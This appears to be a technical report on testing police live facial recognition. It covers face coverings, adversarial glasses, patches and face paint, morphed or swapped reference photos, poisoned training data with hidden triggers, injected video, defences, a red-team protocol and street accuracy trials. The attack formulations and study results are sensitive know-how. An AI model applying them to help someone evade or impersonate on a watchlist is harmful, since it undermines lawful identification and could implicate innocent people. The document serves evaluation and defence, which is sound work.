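Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a presentation is genuine if the person behaves in line with the system's policy, and an attack if the person aims to interfere with the system. A picture doesn't show that aim, so whether a scarf counts as an attack in a test is partly a policy decision, and that decision can completely change how a result looks.

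NIST counted surgical and fabric masks as attacks in its evasion test, and the best algorithms detected practically all of them. That result suits an office that wants bare-faced passport photographs, but for a police force that accepts lawful masks, it means a BPCER of nearly 100% among people who wear them. A buyer who sees "0% missed" in a brochure should ask whether the attacks included ordinary face coverings.

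If 5% of a crowd of 30,000 wore a scarf or mask, and the software flagged all of them along with 1% of everyone else, it would produce about 1,800 alarms. Officers who spent two minutes with each of the 1,500 people with covered faces would need 50 hours, perhaps to find one wanted person. The rest would include people who cover their faces because of illness, religion or cold weather, and people who don't want police to scan them. People are free to cover their faces unless a section 60AA order is in force. Stopping them would put pressure on people to uncover, as the Romford case suggests, especially on those who cover their faces every day.

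Igene and colleagues offer a partial solution by treating props as a separate class, so that a scarf need not count as a fake face. Their best network classified 99% of the footage with props correctly. The weakest network got only 55.5% right when the phone filmed from 75 metres. The networks' most common error was to classify a bare face as one with props. The researchers consider it riskier to mistake a real person wearing props for someone with a fake face, which could lead police to stop that person by mistake.

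A force can avoid most of this harm by never issuing an alert for a face covering alone. It should still include covered faces in its tests, because coverings affect how many people on the watchlist the system finds. The evaluator should report TPIR and BPCER separately for people with bare faces, glasses, scarves, surgical masks and religious veils. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need to test 300 veil wearers without a false alarm to show that the software wrongly flags fewer than 1% of them.

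## Testing against patterns and data designed to mislead the software

An adversarial input is an image or physical pattern computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Unlike a scarf, which defeats recognition by covering the face, it can work when most of the face is visible. These attacks often succeed in simulations, but they are usually less effective with real cameras and faces. People with access to the reference images, the training data or the video link can also mislead a system without wearing a disguise or pattern.

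### The attacker's problem

Let x be a picture of the attacker, f(x) its template, s the comparison score and T the match threshold. The attacker chooses a change δ from a permitted set Δ.

Evasion: choose δ in Δ to minimise s(f(x + δ), f(own reference image))

Impersonation: choose δ in Δ to maximise s(f(x + δ), f(target's reference image))

Evasion succeeds if the match score falls below the threshold T, and impersonation succeeds if the score reaches T. Someone with several photographs on the watchlist has to score below T against all of them to evade recognition.

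The changes an attacker is allowed to make largely determine how hard it is to mislead the software. A digital attack might allow a tiny change to every pixel, while a physical attack might allow any printable colour, but only on a pair of glasses. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester states which changes were allowed.

Tiny changes to an image can mislead a network because the network adds up many inputs. A colour image of 112 × 112 pixels contains 37,632 numbers. Suppose one unit in the network gives them all equally strong weights, some positive and some negative. Random changes to the numbers mostly cancel out, but changes whose signs match the weights all move the unit's output in the same direction. Together, they move it about √37,632, or 194, times as far as typical random changes of the same size.

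### Known and unknown networks

In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the network and can calculate how each pixel affects the score, then adjust all the pixels accordingly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the network's internals. They can submit many pictures and watch the scores, or compute the attack on a different network and hope it also works on the target. This can work because networks trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features.

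*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs about 10,000 queries, each returning a score. Someone walking past a police van gets no score and learns at most whether an officer approached them, so they would have to prepare the attack on another network or on their own copy of the product.

The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) calls getting attacks to transfer to unknown commercial systems a central challenge for attackers. It also describes an attack with three-dimensional objects that got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems. Keeping a supplier's network secret makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

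### From the screen to the street

A physical pattern has to work despite printing, bending around a face, changing light, the camera and video compression. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) found that printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, while a digital attack changed each pixel of the face by 1.7 on average. Errors about 13 times as large as the attack's changes would probably obscure them.

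They therefore used bold patterns on glasses frames, which covered 6% of the image in most tests. In street footage, the whole face image might be only 60 × 60 pixels. The frames would then cover about 216 pixels, which compression blurs together.

Loss of image detail hinders someone wearing a pattern to be mistaken for another person more than someone wearing one to avoid recognition. Blur weakens the pattern in both cases, but it also lowers the match score, which helps the person avoiding recognition. The system may therefore still miss that person in poor footage, even though the pattern is weaker.

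Sharif and colleagues tested their glasses on three of the researchers, indoors and at a fixed distance. They attacked two networks they had trained themselves, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Evasion succeeded in 80–100% of images, though one wearer needed larger frames to fool the smaller network. Impersonation succeeded in 16–100% of images across six pairings of wearer and target. When the researchers required a minimum confidence for a match, the success rates for the six pairings were 0%, 0%, 48%, 75%, 100% and 100%.

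These results proved that physical attacks were possible, but the danger to a watchlist is smaller than they suggest. The attackers had full knowledge of the networks, and evasion counted as successful whenever the network ranked somebody else first. They also attacked a commercial service, Face++, but only with digital images. For several of these images, glasses in random colours fooled it immediately, so the computed pattern was unnecessary.

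### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have presented patterns in other ways. Kaznacheev and colleagues used a printed patch. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used face paint, and *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) displayed patterns on a phone screen. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) used an optical illusion that overlays a second face on the first.

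| Study | Software attacked | People and distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaznacheev and colleagues | ArcFace, used to compute the patch, and FaceNet, which was not | 10 people walking towards a camera; distance not reported | Wrong person in 63–72% of frames with ArcFace and 92–99% with FaceNet |
| Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Ten research networks | 20 people at two unspecified distances | Average recognition fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
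| Leonenkova and colleagues | A commercial access control camera | 5 people; distance not reported | Evasion in 48–56% of trials |
| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Five open-source networks | Pictures of 100 people on a screen, less than a metre away | Accepted as someone else in 0.04–13.67% of frames at a false match rate of 1% |

None of these studies tested a police system. The test of a commercial camera came closest, but it provides little evidence. Leonenkova and colleagues describe five patches for each of five people and five trials of each patch, which would make 125 trials per method. But every success rate they report for the camera is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that they ran only 25 trials or that repeated trials of the same patch always gave the same result. With 25 independent trials, a success rate of 56% has a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 73%.

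The face-paint study shows most clearly how much less effective an attack can be outside a simulation. When the researchers used an image generator to add their best pattern to photographs, average recognition fell to 26%. With the same pattern painted on real faces, it was 80%. With a random pattern, it was 95%, so the paint itself lowered recognition by about 5 percentage points and the optimised design by another 15. Results varied widely between networks, with one recognising only 49% of the painted faces and another 97%. The photographs were sharp and evenly lit, so the paint might reduce recognition more in street footage, where scores are already lower.

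Kaznacheev and colleagues' patch worked surprisingly well against FaceNet, the network they hadn't used to design it. Their digital tests suggest that much of this apparent transfer between networks may have been due to FaceNet's poor tolerance of covered faces. A plain grey patch defeated ArcFace in 2% of comparisons and FaceNet in 16%. A patch of skin copied from another person's face defeated ArcFace in 6% and FaceNet in 68%.

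Fitzsimmons and Czajka's results provide little evidence about the risk of impersonation on a watchlist. A system that gives one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, each compared with 16,500 reference images, has a false match rate of about 1 in 100 million comparisons. The study's stricter setting allowed a rate of 1%, about a million times as high. At that setting, nearly all the false matches for the worst-affected network were with a third person, and none were with the intended target.

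### Training against attacks

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which exposes the network to attacks while it learns. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes it as a min-max problem, which in its usual form is

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct answer and L measures the network's error. For each training picture, the inner step searches for the permitted change that causes the largest error. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

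The resulting network resists only the kinds of change in Δ, which limits its value. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) points out that defenders may not know which type of attack they will face. Training against faint noise may not help against bold glasses, so *StyleAT* (2026) combines visible changes to faces with imperceptible ones.

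According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, many studies have confirmed that adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal pictures. The clearest figures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of objects and animals. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a leading method classified 82% of normal pictures correctly and 51% under a strong attack. Using a stronger attacker during training lowered accuracy on normal pictures to 78–79% and barely improved the result under attack. In another study, undefended networks given extra training exceeded 97% on normal pictures.

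A force can work out when such a trade is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defence lowers TPIR from 90% to 85% for people who aren't attacking the system but raises it from 20% to 60% for those who are. If q is the share of listed people who use the attack, the defence finds more people overall only when

40q > 5(1 − q)

So q must exceed 1 in 9. Below that, the force would miss more people in total, though it might accept that if the attackers were especially dangerous.

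### Removing patches and combining results

Another defence searches the image for a suspicious patch and blanks it out or fills it in before recognition. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) compared several such methods on FaceNet. With no defence in place, FaceNet recognised every normal face in the test.

| Defence | Normal faces | First patch attack | Second patch attack |
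|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56% | 43% |
| SAC, which finds and removes patches | 100% | 77% | 43% |
| Jedi, which looks for unusually complex areas | 100% | 74% | 44% |
| Recompressing the whole picture | 44% | 17% | 18% |

SAC and Jedi did not worsen results on normal faces, but they helped against only one of the attacks. A buyer who saw results for only that attack would have greatly overrated them. The normal faces in a police test should also include people with patterned scarves, large glasses and facial tattoos, because a patch detector might wrongly remove these features.

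Combining several networks can help because one pattern may not fool them all, but the benefit depends on the alert rule. If any of three networks can trigger an alert, a concealer has to fool all three. But each stranger then has three chances of a false match, so five wrong alerts in a crowd could become as many as 15. Raising the thresholds to prevent this lowers TPIR. If all three networks have to agree, an impostor has to fool them all, but a concealer needs to fool only one. The consensus method of Pangelinan and colleagues, which requires ten networks to agree, would help against impostors but make evasion easier.

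A system that keeps the highest score from all the frames of one walk past the camera is harder to evade, because the pattern has to work in every frame. If the pattern works in 65% of frames and ten frames are independent, it works in all ten only 1.3% of the time. Real frames from one walk are closely related, so the chance is between 1.3% and 65%. Keeping the highest score also makes impersonation easier, because an impostor needs to match in only one frame.

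### Certified bounds

Most defences have only resisted the attacks that somebody tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit. Suppose someone proves that no permitted change can move a comparison score by more than B. A listed person whose normal score is s will then still trigger an alert if

s − B ≥ T

With T = 0.60 and B = 0.08, a clear picture scoring 0.70 is safe, but a blurred one scoring 0.65 is not. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes a face recognition model with a proven limit on the size of change it can withstand.

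Other certificates cover patches of a known maximum size. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes many copies of a picture and blanks out a different area in each, so that some copies hide the patch wherever it is. If the network's output is correct for every masked copy of the clean picture, a voting rule can recover that output after an attack.

They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Normal accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.8% to 84.5%. For 75.5% of the pictures, they could guarantee a correct answer despite any patch covering 2% of the image. The main drawback is the amount of computing required. Their formula gives 1,176 masked copies per picture for this setting, which is a heavy load for a live camera.

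The guarantee is also narrow. It covers one rectangular patch, so a certificate for 2% would not apply to glasses that cover 6% or to paint across the whole face. The experiment classified objects, whereas a police system has to tell thousands of similar faces apart. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies certified detection, which has a more modest aim. It guarantees a warning about a harmful patch but need not recover the right answer.

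### Why the attacker must know the defence

Suppose a detector gives a pattern an alarm score d, and patterns above a certain score cause a warning. A concealer who knows about the detector can include it in the calculation:

choose δ in Δ to minimise s(f(x + δ), f(own reference image)) + λ × d(x + δ)

The number λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the detector. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector will probably produce the kind of pattern it was built to catch. A weak defence can therefore score very well in a test that uses old patterns.

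*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, could substantially bypass existing defences. SAC, which had seemed effective against one of the face attacks, was easy to bypass, while some other methods resisted well. In *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), recognition also fell significantly under adaptive attack, but beating the defence required patterns that had much less effect on an undefended network.

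### Morphed and generated reference images

An attacker can also target the photograph on file. A simple model shows why a morph can match both of the people whose faces it blends. Suppose the morph's template lies exactly halfway between theirs. If the two people's templates have a cosine score of c with each other, each of them scores

√((1 + c)/2)

against the morph. With c = 0.1, that is 0.74. If a new photograph of one of them would score 0.8 against their own clear photograph, it would score about 0.59 against the morph, which is enough to match at a threshold of 0.5.

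Better recognition doesn't solve the problem of morphs. A network that lowers c from 0.1 to 0 reduces the score against the morph only from 0.74 to 0.71. This fits the results that NIST's Mei Ngan presented in 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, the miss rates of leading developers' software had fallen markedly over seven years, but its vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

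Separate software can look for morphs, either by examining one picture for traces of editing or by comparing it with a trusted photograph of the same person. Ngan and Grother (2025) conclude in *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* that some detectors are now accurate enough to be useful in practice. A buyer still needs results for the exact product and for several kinds of morph. Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained four single-image detectors and tested them on 100 digital morphs, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 3% of genuine pictures. Two detectors missed no morphs, one missed 40% and one missed all 100.

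False alarms matter because morphs are rare. Suppose a police database imports a million passport photographs, 100 of which are morphs. A detector that finds 90% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would produce about 10,090 warnings, and only 90 would be right. Staff would need a second, trusted photograph of each person to check the warnings. NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation now also tests software that tries to recover the original faces from a morph. Police should treat a recovered face as a weak lead, since the software may have invented parts of it.

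Ngan and Grother note that trusted photo capture reduces the threat significantly, but an insider could still replace a custody photograph with a morph or an AI-generated face that belongs to nobody. If the replacement were an AI-generated face, the system would stop finding the wanted person. A force can detect such swaps by computing a digital fingerprint of each file when staff take the photograph and regularly checking the file against it.

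### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Someone who can alter the training pictures may be able to build a weakness into the network by adding manipulated examples that train it to respond to a trigger, such as a particular pattern. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), an early paper on the subject, used the example of an office door that opens for the wrong person. The network still performs well on normal faces, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem unless the test pictures include the trigger.

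The same risk applies to software that detects fake faces, as *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) points out. But *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) considers these attacks far from feasible for outsiders, who usually have no access to the training data. The threat comes from insiders at the supplier and anyone who can tamper with the datasets or ready-made networks the supplier uses.

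Suppliers can try to remove triggers without finding them. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), a simple trigger in a face recognition network worked 83% of the time. Pruning, which removes parts of the network that normal pictures hardly use, reduced this to 11%. Further training on clean pictures reduced it to 3%. The dataset had only 14 pictures of each person, which made the trigger unusually easy to remove. Triggers designed to survive these treatments lasted better. Police should therefore also ask where the training data came from, who could change it and whether the installed network is the same file the evaluator tested.

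### Video injected behind the camera

Someone who injects video into a live deployment could use an old recording to hide everyone walking past, or an artificial one to set off alerts for people who aren't there. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, attackers have turned to injection partly because good liveness software easily detects when a face is being shown on a screen.

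Europe has a provisional specification for testing defences, CEN/TS 18099, published in November 2024. It is initially valid for three years, and after two years the standards body asks its members whether to make it a full European standard. Its counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in mid-2026.

These documents are only a partial guide for police. The European one was written for remote identity checks, in which a person uses their own phone or computer. It excludes tests of how well cryptographic protections work, which are the main defence for a street camera that sends video to a van or control room. A police test therefore needs a network security specialist to check that the software rejects video from unknown sources and detects repeated or missing frames. These checks wouldn't cover interference with the camera's electronics, which *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference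 Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) examines. Such interference also falls outside the definition of a presentation attack.

### A test protocol

The evaluator should first fix how much the attackers know and how much they may try. The budgets below are suggestions.

| Attacker | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public information and other networks | 5 designs, no scores |
| Owner of the same product | A copy that returns scores | 10,000 comparisons, 10 designs |
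| Insider | The network, its defences and the threshold | Two weeks of computing, 10 designs |

The evaluator should report a separate result for each row. If the insider succeeds often and the outsider rarely, that would show that the system depends heavily on secrecy. The attackers should choose their best design with one group of volunteers, and the evaluator should measure it with another, because the design that does best in the first group may do so by chance.

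Every volunteer in the second group should be on the test watchlist and make four kinds of pass in random order: with nothing added, with a plain object of the same size, with a random pattern and with the computed one. Comparing the last two shows the effect of the computation. To reliably detect a fall in TPIR from 95% to 80%, a test needs about 75 people, each making one pass of each kind. For impersonation tests, the evaluator should first check that the volunteer doesn't already match the target.

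Evaluators should run the software at the threshold and watchlist size that police will use. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) recommends testing whether an attack lasts over time, works with different cameras and distances, and uses an object that someone could plausibly wear. Evaluators should therefore record results for each whole pass in front of the camera as well as for each frame, by day and after dark. They should also record whether staff noticed the pattern, because one that defeats the software is of little use if it draws officers' attention.

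More attempts help an impostor but make it harder for someone to avoid recognition throughout. If attempts are independent, an impostor with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Someone who has to pass five cameras, with a 56% chance of evading each, has only about a 6% chance of evading all five. Testers should always report a success rate with the number of attempts it refers to.

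Tests of altered photographs, triggers and injected video should be run on an isolated copy of the system so that they don't change anyone's real record. The evaluator can plant a known number of morphs, swapped photographs and false recordings, then count how many the staff and software find and how long they take.

The full results should go only to the supplier and the force's security staff, with a deadline for fixing the weakness. Attackers who know about the fix should then retest the software. Leonenkova and colleagues shared their findings with the camera's manufacturer, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues withheld their photographs of painted faces. The public report can give the type of attack, the attackers' access and budget, the success rates and whether the fix worked, but should leave out the patterns and the settings that produced them.

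## Running an accuracy trial in the street

Laboratory tests can show how much blur or a mask lowers comparison scores, but not how many wanted people a police van would find on a given street. An evaluator has to measure that by putting volunteers on a watchlist, sending them past the cameras and recording every pass. Two British studies did this with Corsight's software at the same match threshold. One found a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 89% and the other 51%, and most of the gap is unexplained.

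### Technology, scenario and operational evaluations

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard on testing biometric systems, distinguishes three types of evaluation.

| Type | What it tests | People and place | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The software alone, on stored images or video | Anyone whose pictures the tester has collected | The buyer's own cameras, settings and staff |
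| Scenario | The complete system | Volunteers in a realistic setting that the tester controls | The behaviour of a real crowd |
| Operational | The complete system in actual use | The real site and the real public | How many listed people passed without an alert |

A technology evaluation is easy to repeat. If a tester runs two products on the same video, any difference in the results comes from the software. An operational evaluation has real conditions, but nobody knows which passers-by are on the watchlist unless the police send some known people past the cameras.

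Between 2016 and 2019 the Metropolitan Police ran ten trials that looked for people it wanted, unlike controlled tests with volunteers, according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards*. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was "81 per cent inaccurate", because Fussey and Murray could confirm only eight of the 42 alerts they observed. That figure is a share of alerts, so it leaves out any wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

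### How the National Physical Laboratory's trial worked

The laboratory's test of Corsight was a technology evaluation, but it used video from real streets. In the summer of 2022, volunteers joined the crowd at four live deployments in London and one in Cardiff, where about 132,000 members of the public also walked past. The police used their own watchlist, which did not include the volunteers, so no officer would stop a volunteer because of a correct match.

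The 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, were actors and extras from agencies, along with some police cadets under 18. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The National Physical Laboratory considered that having fewer volunteers would make differences between demographic groups harder to detect.

Each volunteer had a photograph taken on the day of their walks, facing the camera in even light and without glasses or a mask. The laboratory combined these pictures with 180,000 "filler" images, custody photographs of about 116,000 other people. The fillers made the test of false alerts fairly realistic, but the test of TPIR was easier than real police work because the volunteers' photographs were recent and clear.

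Two cameras covered the zone of recognition. Volunteers walked through it ten times, taking at least a minute for each round trip. They could talk and walk in pairs, but not in large groups. Staff scanned the barcode on each volunteer's badge for every walk, producing a log of 3,988 passes.

The log let the laboratory count passes in which the software never found a face. The volunteers probably seldom lowered their heads, because staff had told them not to look down at their phones.

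The laboratory later ran the stored video through Corsight's software twice. In the first run the watchlist contained the volunteers and the fillers, so every pass was a mated search. In the other it contained only the fillers, so the same passes were non-mated searches. Each pass therefore counted towards both error rates. The software logged every match that scored 35 or more, so the laboratory could calculate results for any higher threshold without running the video again.

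Before the analysis, staff deleted matches involving the public. They used the times in the log, and the lanyards visible in many of the pictures, to work out which volunteer had caused each false match. They then calculated a TPIR and a false positive identification rate (FPIR) for each volunteer and averaged each rate across the group.

At threshold 55, TPIR was 89.3%, and the seven false alerts led to the estimate of 1 in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000.

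### Seven false alerts from three people

An Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman caused all seven false alerts. The results for each group show that the men caused one each and the woman caused five in about ten walks. FPIR was 0.83% among the 60 Black women, which is five false alerts in about 600 passes.

The headline rate therefore depends heavily on one volunteer. If she had not taken part, there would have been two false alerts, and the estimate for a watchlist of 18,000 would have been about 1 in 20,000. If another volunteer had had as many false alerts as she did, the estimate would have been about 1 in 3,300. The laboratory's standard error suggests an upper limit of roughly 1 in 2,300, although this calculation is unreliable because only three people had false alerts.

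An average rate also doesn't show what happens to a person like her. Suppose all five of her alerts were against the same filler photograph. A random watchlist one tenth the size would have a 10% chance of including that photograph. If it did, she would set off an alert about every second time she walked past; otherwise she would set off none. Someone like her who lives near a regular deployment site could be stopped repeatedly, even though the average FPIR is very low.

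Evaluators should check whether a repeated false match is in fact correct, since a volunteer could have an old custody photograph among the fillers. In this case the matches appear to have been false, because none of the false alerts scored above 61, whereas the software gave the right person at least 63 in 83% of mated passes.

Misses cluster by person too. A standard formula converts repeated walks into an equivalent number of independent ones:

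equivalent passes = people × walks ÷ (1 + (walks − 1) × ρ)

Here "walks" means walks per person, and ρ measures how similar the results of one person's walks are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If all 3,988 passes had been independent, the standard error of TPIR would have been about 0.5 percentage points. The laboratory's analysis by person gives 0.9, so the passes were worth only about 1,200 independent ones and ρ was about 0.27. Using that value, an evaluator who can afford 2,000 passes has these options:

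| People | Walks each | Equivalent independent passes | Margin of error at a TPIR of 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 330 | ±3.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 580 | ±2.5 points |
| 400 | 5 | 960 | ±2.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.4 points |

Recruiting and photographing people costs more than asking them to walk again, so the best choice is usually somewhere in the middle.

Clustering also makes it hard to compare groups. The laboratory found no statistically significant demographic difference in FPIR at threshold 55, but only three people had false alerts, so the test had little chance of finding one. At threshold 45, false alerts affected 27 volunteers, and FPIR was 5.0% for Black women and zero for white women, measured against all 180,000 fillers. The laboratory could see this difference only because it used a very large watchlist and recorded scores well below the threshold police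 use.

### Why results differed from day to day

TPIR varied more between deployments than the broad differences between ethnic groups or between men and women.

| Deployment in 2022 | Passers-by per minute | Volunteers | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 57 | 71 | 84% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 73 | 60 | 91% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 79 | 89 | 85% |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 67 | 136 | 93% |
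| Queen Street, Cardiff, 13 August | 26 | 45 | 91% |

Neither the size of the crowd nor the street itself explains the pattern. Cardiff was by far the quietest site, yet its TPIR was the same as on one of the busiest days in Oxford Street, and results in Oxford Street differed by seven points within a week. The angle of the sun or the exact position of the cameras might have mattered.

Differences between the volunteers may also have affected the results. Judging by the numbers, each volunteer took part on only one day, so an evaluator can't separate the effect of the day from the effect of who turned up. The laboratory points out, for example, that more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, the day with the best results. A future trial could largely solve this by asking 30 or 40 people to return for every deployment and comparing their results from day to day.

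### The same footage with NEC's software

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) originally used this footage to test NEC's NeoFace, the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. That study covered three police uses of facial recognition, including live use. The force's false alert rate of 1 in 6,000, from earlier examples, is close to Corsight's 1 in 5,700. But the rates are comparable only if the watchlists are the same size, and one volunteer caused most of Corsight's false alerts, so the rates can't show which product is better.

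Biometric Update reports that when the laboratory lowered the threshold for NEC's software to 0.58 and 0.56, it produced more false positives, and racial disparities in them. Corsight's false matches also became significantly uneven at thresholds of 50 and below. This suggests that the problem is not limited to one supplier, although both tests used the same 401 people, so neither result can fully confirm the other.

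Reusing footage makes products easier to compare, but it ties every result to the cameras and weather of summer 2022. It also removes the time limits of live operation, because software can process stored video more slowly than a crowd walks past a van. According to the 2023 study, running in real time may limit how many faces and frames the software can process.

### Half the listed people missed in Chelmsford

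In February 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge tested the system that Essex Police was using. According to Liberty Investigates, they had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans during live deployments in Chelmsford. Essex Police says Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey wrote the report, which appeared in March 2026. Jennings describes the study as a broad replication of the laboratory's work on NEC. It was partly a scenario evaluation, because the subjects were volunteers, and partly an operational one, because the vans, the crowd and the live processing were real.

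At threshold 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It therefore missed 49%, compared with 11% in the laboratory's test.

Chance can't account for the 39-point gap. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* reports a total of 2,251 observations, or about 12 per actor. Even if only half the actors were on the watchlist, and their walks were as closely related as those in the laboratory's trial, the margin of error would be about six points.

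On the laboratory's footage, raising the threshold from 55 to 63 lowered TPIR only from 89% to 83%. If every score in Chelmsford had been eight points lower, TPIR would therefore have been about 83%. To explain the Chelmsford result, either the scores must have fallen much further than that, or the software must have failed to find a usable face in many passes.

### Possible explanations for the gap

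**Light.** The laboratory's volunteers walked in bright summer sun, and the actors walked in February. A winter afternoon gives less light and a lower sun, which can leave faces in shadow. Essex Police says both studies found that environmental conditions affected identification, but it gives no results by time of day or weather. TPIR varied by nine points even between sunny days, so winter light could plausibly lower it by more than that, but it is unknown whether the drop could reach 39 points.

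**Camera set-up.** The laboratory tested Corsight's software on video from the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police deployments. It did not test the cameras, lenses or vans that Essex Police used. If those cameras were badly focused or aimed, or captured faces with too few pixels, the problem would have shown up in the Chelmsford trial but not in the laboratory test. Bland's comment to Liberty Investigates was about cameras "set up as they have been in Essex". Jennings reports later changes to lenses and camera settings, but not how they affected TPIR.

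A van that can't analyse every face in a busy scene will miss some people whom the same software would find in a recording. The Essex Police (2026) policy on live facial recognition refers to a setting that limits how many faces the software analyses in each frame. A low limit could cause the software to miss faces in a dense crowd, but the policy does not give the limit the force used.

The laboratory may have tested a later version of the software than the one used for the actors' walks. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, three months after the walks. The supplier also changed the algorithm in response to the Cambridge results, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the laboratory tested it before or after that change. An update would explain the whole gap only if it eliminated nearly four fifths of the misses. Correcting a setting could perhaps do that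 more easily than improving the neural network.

**Walking instructions.** The Cambridge researchers asked how "occlusions", things that hide part of the face, were related to differences between groups. That suggests some of the actors' faces were partly covered, as one would expect in February. If the software had found 89% of the actors with visible faces and none of the others, faces must have been hidden in 43% of passes. That seems too many, but hidden faces could account for part of the gap. If faces were hidden in a fifth of passes and the software missed all of them, TPIR for the rest would be 63%.

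The laboratory used reference photographs taken the same day. Jennings does not say when or how the Cambridge researchers photographed their actors. Using photographs a few weeks old should hardly affect modern software, but low resolution could. Essex Police had put tiny images on its watchlists on other occasions, so a similar mistake could have happened in the trial, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

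Camera set-up and light seem the most likely main causes, because the laboratory's design protected its results from both. Several smaller effects could also have combined. The teams may also have counted differently. The laboratory merged the pictures from two cameras into one pass. If the Cambridge researchers counted each camera separately, a person recognised by only one camera would count as one success and one miss.

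The number of false alerts is also puzzling. At the laboratory's estimated rate for a watchlist of 1,800, about the size Essex normally uses, 2,251 passes should produce 0.04 false alerts, but the Cambridge researchers recorded six. Some may have occurred at thresholds below 55, or because the system confused actors with each other, and the trial's watchlist may have been larger. But even at a threshold of 45, the expected number based on the laboratory's results is only 0.3. Essex recorded four false alerts among 2.6 million faces in its own deployments.

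### What would settle it

The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, suggested that the force bring the two teams together to work out why their results differed. The force's later summary of the studies says they "both showed that the algorithm used performs at a high level". It doesn't give either study's TPIR or explain the difference.

If the Chelmsford video still exists, running it through the software version that the laboratory tested would help explain the gap between the 51% and 89% TPIRs. If TPIR stayed near 51%, the cause would be the video images, the reference photographs or the counting. If it rose towards 89%, the cause would be the old software version, its settings or the live processing. The evaluator could then replace the reference photographs and run the video again.

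Lowering the threshold in the replay would give another clue. If TPIR rose steeply, the software was finding the faces but giving them low scores. If TPIR barely changed, the software was not finding the faces, and the force should check the cameras first. Essex Police normally deletes deployment footage within 31 days, though it can keep data for an evaluation. Anyone planning a trial should arrange to keep the video, with the volunteers' consent and strict limits on what happens to the pictures of the public.

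The studies' results for ethnic groups conflict less than their main figures suggest. The Cambridge trial found that the system correctly identified about 10 more Black people than white people per 100 of each. The laboratory found a gap of three percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was about four points, so the true gap could have been as large as seven. A high TPIR also leaves less room for a gap. In the laboratory's test, the software missed white volunteers 1.35 times as often as Black ones. If the system in Chelmsford identified, say, 48% of white people and 58% of Black people, it missed white people 1.24 times as often.

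### From benchmark to street

Corsight's results show how much less accurate facial recognition can be on the street than in a benchmark test. Jennings reports that Corsight's software correctly identified 99.8% of people in a 2022 US Department of Homeland Security test that aimed to reproduce busy real-world conditions. It therefore missed 0.2% of people, compared with 11% in the laboratory's test and 49% in Chelmsford. The software versions probably differed, so the comparison is rough.

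The same contrast applies to other suppliers. Policing Insight reports that the 16 best algorithms in NIST's benchmark miss fewer than 1% of people when FPIR is held at 0.3%. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* argues that such benchmarks are useful for tracking progress but do not necessarily predict how a system will perform in the real world. The results from London and Chelmsford support this. A benchmark can still help a buyer reject weak software, since an algorithm that struggles with clear photographs is unlikely to do better with images taken in the street.

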